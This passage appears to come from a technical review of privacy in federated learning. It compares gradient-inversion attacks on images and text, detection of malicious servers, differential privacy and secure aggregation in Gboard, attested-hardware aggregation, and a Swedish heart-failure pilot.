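Attacks that use image generators were less successful than their images suggest. GGL produced convincing images of the correct class even when the researchers replaced the client's gradient with random noise, because the content came from the label and the generator's training. CI-Net recovered actual pixels, but only from networks with sigmoid activations, which modern image networks rarely use. Its success against pruned gradients in the earlier comparison of defences is therefore weak evidence that pruning fails in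 networks with ReLU.

In *SoK*, a review with its own experiments, Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) also found that gradient inversion is a limited threat to practical systems and that simple processing of the gradients is an effective defence. Guo and colleagues go further, saying that users need not worry about current inversion attacks if they use complex networks without sigmoid activations, large batches and several local steps, and check the models the server sends. That advice comes from experiments on image reconstruction, so it doesn't apply to membership inference or to text.

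### Why text is easier to recover

A pixel can take any value in a range, so a small error in the search produces a slightly wrong image. With text, an attacker can test candidate tokens and sentences against the gradient and discard those that don't fit, as DAGER does.

*SOMP* uses the gradient a client sends to shortlist tokens, builds candidate sentences from them, and looks for a small set of sentences whose gradients add up to the client's. In a test with the language model GPT-J-6B, the client computed one gradient on 16 film reviews. The recovered text scored 76 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words two texts share in the same order. The older attack DAGER scored 32. On two datasets of shorter texts, SOMP scored 90 and 93.

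After 2 to 20 local passes, the recovered text scored about 94 to 100 on ROUGE-1, which counts shared words regardless of order. High scores don't prove that the attacker reconstructed every sentence, but an attacker who recovers nearly all the words in a patient's notes may not need their exact order. So in these experiments, the protection that Guo and colleagues found in FedAvg did not extend to text.

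Clients, as well as the server, can be attackers. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a curious client that uses only the models the server sends to everyone. It works out the average gradient from successive models and subtracts its own share, which leaves the average gradient of the other clients.

The attacker builds candidate sentences and keeps those whose gradients appear in this remainder at a consistent scale for at least three different tokens. It then subtracts the accepted sentences' contributions and repeats the search, much as the cascading attack does with photographs. Every sentence it accepted was correct. It recovered up to 80.2% of the other clients' sentences exactly, from averages containing up to four times as many tokens as the model's hidden states have dimensions. DAGER stops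 working when the number of tokens is about equal to the number of dimensions.

Secure aggregation would not prevent this attack, because the attacker doesn't need any individual update. Adding noise to the average before the server releases the new model would limit it. The test was also easier for the attacker than a test of standard FedAvg. Shrikanth and colleagues call their procedure FedAvg, but each client sends one raw gradient, which is usually called FedSGD. If clients took several local steps, the subtraction would no longer be exact.

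Sending only the small LoRA matrices doesn't reliably protect text either. *MineGrad* (2026) simulated 100 clients training text classifiers this way and recovered the text perfectly or almost perfectly. Longer texts were harder to recover, and larger matrices leaked more. In Guo and colleagues' LoRA experiments, the attack succeeded on small images but did poorly on ImageNet photographs.

### Where the studies still disagree

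The paper on the cascading attack says that researchers have underestimated the leakage, while Valadi and colleagues call reconstruction improbable in modern systems, but the two papers tested very different things.

| Study | Data and network | What the attacker read | What it recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valadi and colleagues | ImageNet photographs, five modern classifiers | Gradient of one image | A partial picture from one classifier |
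| Guo and colleagues | CIFAR-100 photographs, ResNet-18 | Total change after one to five local passes | Pictures with pixel errors of 17% or more |
| Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi | Eight image and sensor datasets, untrained two-layer network | One gradient on 128 records | 2% to 100% of the batch, exactly |
| *SOMP* | Film reviews, GPT-J-6B | One gradient on 16 texts | Text scoring 76 out of 100 |
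| Shrikanth and colleagues | Sentences, language model | Average of one gradient per client | Up to 80% of sentences, exactly |

The first layer explains much of the gap for photographs, because the cascading attack needs a fully connected layer that reads the raw input and the modern classifiers have none. The attack's exact calculation also requires a single gradient. Both results can therefore be right. A hospital training a small network on tables of patient records is close to the cascading attack's conditions, while one training a large detector on photographs is close to those of Valadi and colleagues.

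It remains unclear how much exact attacks would recover from trained image networks after several local steps. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi left that case to future work, and Valadi and colleagues tested only gradient matching. The studies also differ in what they count as a failure. An attack that recovers 2% of a batch looks weak on average but completely exposes those two or three people.

### Would a client notice a malicious server?

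A server that changes the model can reconstruct training data far better. In tests by Guo and colleagues, one attack inserted a layer of 1,000 neurons at the front of ResNet-18 and exactly recovered at least 60 of 64 pictures with batches of up to 64. But they consider such attacks impractical because clients can easily spot the extra layer.

Later attacks change only the parameters, not the architecture. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) proposes that clients look for statistically improbable weights and unusual loss and gradient behaviour, and reports that this detects the newer attacks without changing the training protocol. *Hear No Evil* (2025) has clients check the parameters before local training, and argues that with such checks, malicious servers are not a serious threat to practical systems.

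Neither paper could test ARES, which Gong and colleagues published in 2026. Its identical neurons would probably fail a check for improbable weights, though an attacker who knew about the check might disguise them.

Detection also requires clients to control their own software. Hospitals can each run a detector and stop training if it raises an alarm. A phone's owner usually runs whatever the keyboard app's operator has installed, so a detector written by that operator gives little protection against the operator.

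### Noise in Google's keyboard

Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, uses language models to suggest the next word, complete phrases and choose between possible corrections. Google trains these models on what people type, using model updates sent from their phones. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) reports that a next-word model for Spanish, deployed in February 2022, was the first in production with a formal privacy guarantee. By 2023, Google required differential privacy for all new Gboard language models trained this way.

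*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty such models, all small recurrent networks with roughly 2 to 6 million parameters. Each model learns from a population of 0.8 to 16.6 million phones, with at least 6,500 taking part in each round. The privacy guarantee covers everything a user contributed.

Google states its budgets as $\rho$, the parameter of zero-concentrated differential privacy, a variant of DP. A single release with Gaussian noise $z$ times a user's largest possible contribution has $\rho = 1/(2z^2)$. The Spanish model had $\rho = 0.81$, so its entire training revealed no more about a user than one release with noise 0.79 times that contribution. The other models had $\rho$ between 0.2 and 2.

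The formula $\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$ converts these into the usual budget. The table uses $\delta = 10^{-8}$, which is less than one divided by the largest population. The last column gives the highest possible accuracy of a membership test with even odds, for an attacker who sees every released model and knows all the other users' data.

| $\rho$ | Noise in one equivalent release | $\varepsilon$ | Best membership accuracy |
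|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.58 | 4.0 | 62% |
| 0.81 | 0.79 | 8.5 | 74% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 14.1 | 84% |

A membership test against the Spanish model can be right at most 74% of the time. The limit calculated from $\varepsilon = 8.5$ alone is much looser, at 99.98%, because converting to $\varepsilon$ discards the information that the noise is Gaussian. A real attacker would do worse than 74% because they know much less than the attacker assumed in this limit. If someone typed a secret that an attacker could guess with a probability of one in a million, the privacy budget allows at most about a 0.5% chance of success, leaving $\delta$ aside.

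### Why millions of phones make this possible

The usual privacy accounting for DP-SGD assumes that the server picks participants at random. Google can't do that, because phones join only when they are charging and on an unmetered connection. Google therefore uses DP-FTRL, which protects running totals of the updates.

Suppose training has eight rounds. The server adds separate noise to the sum of each round, each pair of rounds, each group of four, and all eight. To get the total after seven rounds, it adds the noisy sums for rounds 1–4, rounds 5–6 and round 7, so the total contains three portions of noise instead of seven. A phone that took part only in round 5 affects four of the noisy sums, and the noise has to hide its influence on all four.

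A phone that returns later affects more sums, so the budget depends on how often each phone takes part. With 4.21 million Spanish-language phones and 6,500 per round, up to 647 rounds could pass before any phone had to return. Google made phones wait 24 hours before taking part again, and the shortest gap it observed was 313 rounds. In a population of one million, the shortest gap can't exceed 153 rounds, so a phone could take part about 20 times in 3,000 rounds.

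Group size matters even more. Xu and colleagues compared rounds of 500 phones with a noise multiplier of 0.54 and rounds of 6,500 phones with a multiplier of 7. In both cases, the noise in the average was about 0.1% of one phone's largest possible contribution, and the models were about equally accurate. But the noise in the sum, which has to hide each phone's contribution, was 13 times as large with 6,500 phones. With larger groups, phones also take part again sooner, which weakens privacy, but the overall guarantee generally still improves.

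Three hospitals can't copy this approach because, with a noise multiplier of 7, the noise in their average would be 2.3 times as large as the largest update one hospital could send. A team of three delivery robots would have the same problem, and would also send values far more often than a phone that joins every few hundred rounds.

### Secure aggregation in production

Google also used secure aggregation for two of its models. The server still added the noise, so it saw the exact sum, and Xu and colleagues assume that the server is honest but curious. For the other models, a server that did not follow the protocol could have examined individual updates.

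Combining secure aggregation with noise is complicated because secure aggregation needs whole numbers. Each phone clips its update, multiplies it by a large constant, applies a random rotation that spreads its length evenly over the parameters, and rounds. Rounding can make the update longer than the clipping limit, so the noise has to be scaled to the greater length. With 2.4 million parameters, rounding could lengthen an update scaled to a length of 100 to about 780. An update scaled to 100,000 would grow by less than 0.01%, but the phone would have to send more bits per parameter.

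### Aggregation inside attested hardware

In *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), Eichner, Ramage and colleagues at Google acknowledge that basic federated systems offer limited protection against a malicious operator. They cite the familiar drawbacks of local and central noise, and say that secure aggregation scales poorly and is vulnerable to fake participants.

One proposal is to do the aggregation in a *trusted execution environment*, a part of a processor that hides its contents from the machine's owner. It can produce a signed proof, called an attestation, of which program it is running. If the program's source code is public, outsiders can check that it adds the promised noise. Daly and colleagues explained in their 2024 retrospective that a phone can then restrict its upload to a fixed list of approved computations.

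According to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), Google first used this design in production to discover new words that Gboard users type, and training models this way was still a promising prospect. Google has since begun training models this way in production. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gboard models now train faster and reach better accuracy under smaller privacy budgets than in the earlier system. Outsiders can verify the central DP guarantee for the first time.

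Part of the gain comes from timing. In the older system, the order of contributions depended on when phones were charging. The new system can feed contributions into training on the schedule that gives the best privacy guarantee.

The design requires users to trust the hardware and the published code instead of the operator. The central noise wouldn't protect against an attacker who broke the hardware's isolation, because the exact contributions are inside the hardware.

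### A heart-failure project in Sweden

Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning in a pilot project to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY) reviewed the project. According to Valadi and colleagues, IMY concluded that the local model weights might contain sensitive information under the project's conditions, and that an attack, though not trivial, could reconstruct private information from the other participant. The project was not extended.

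Their account mentions neither noise nor encryption in the pilot. Secure aggregation would have added little with only two participants, since either could work out the other's update from the sum. The data were tables of patient records, and Valadi and colleagues themselves point out that the reassuring results on photographs don't apply to such data. A small network trained on these records may be open to attacks that recover data exactly through a fully connected first layer. Several local training steps and larger batches would make an attack harder, but the authority had good reason not to treat the weights as harmless.

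Official attitudes in Sweden have since become more favourable. Valadi and colleagues cite a 2026 government inquiry as part of a shift towards treating federated learning and similar techniques as ways to share data responsibly, provided that each project's specific privacy risks are assessed.
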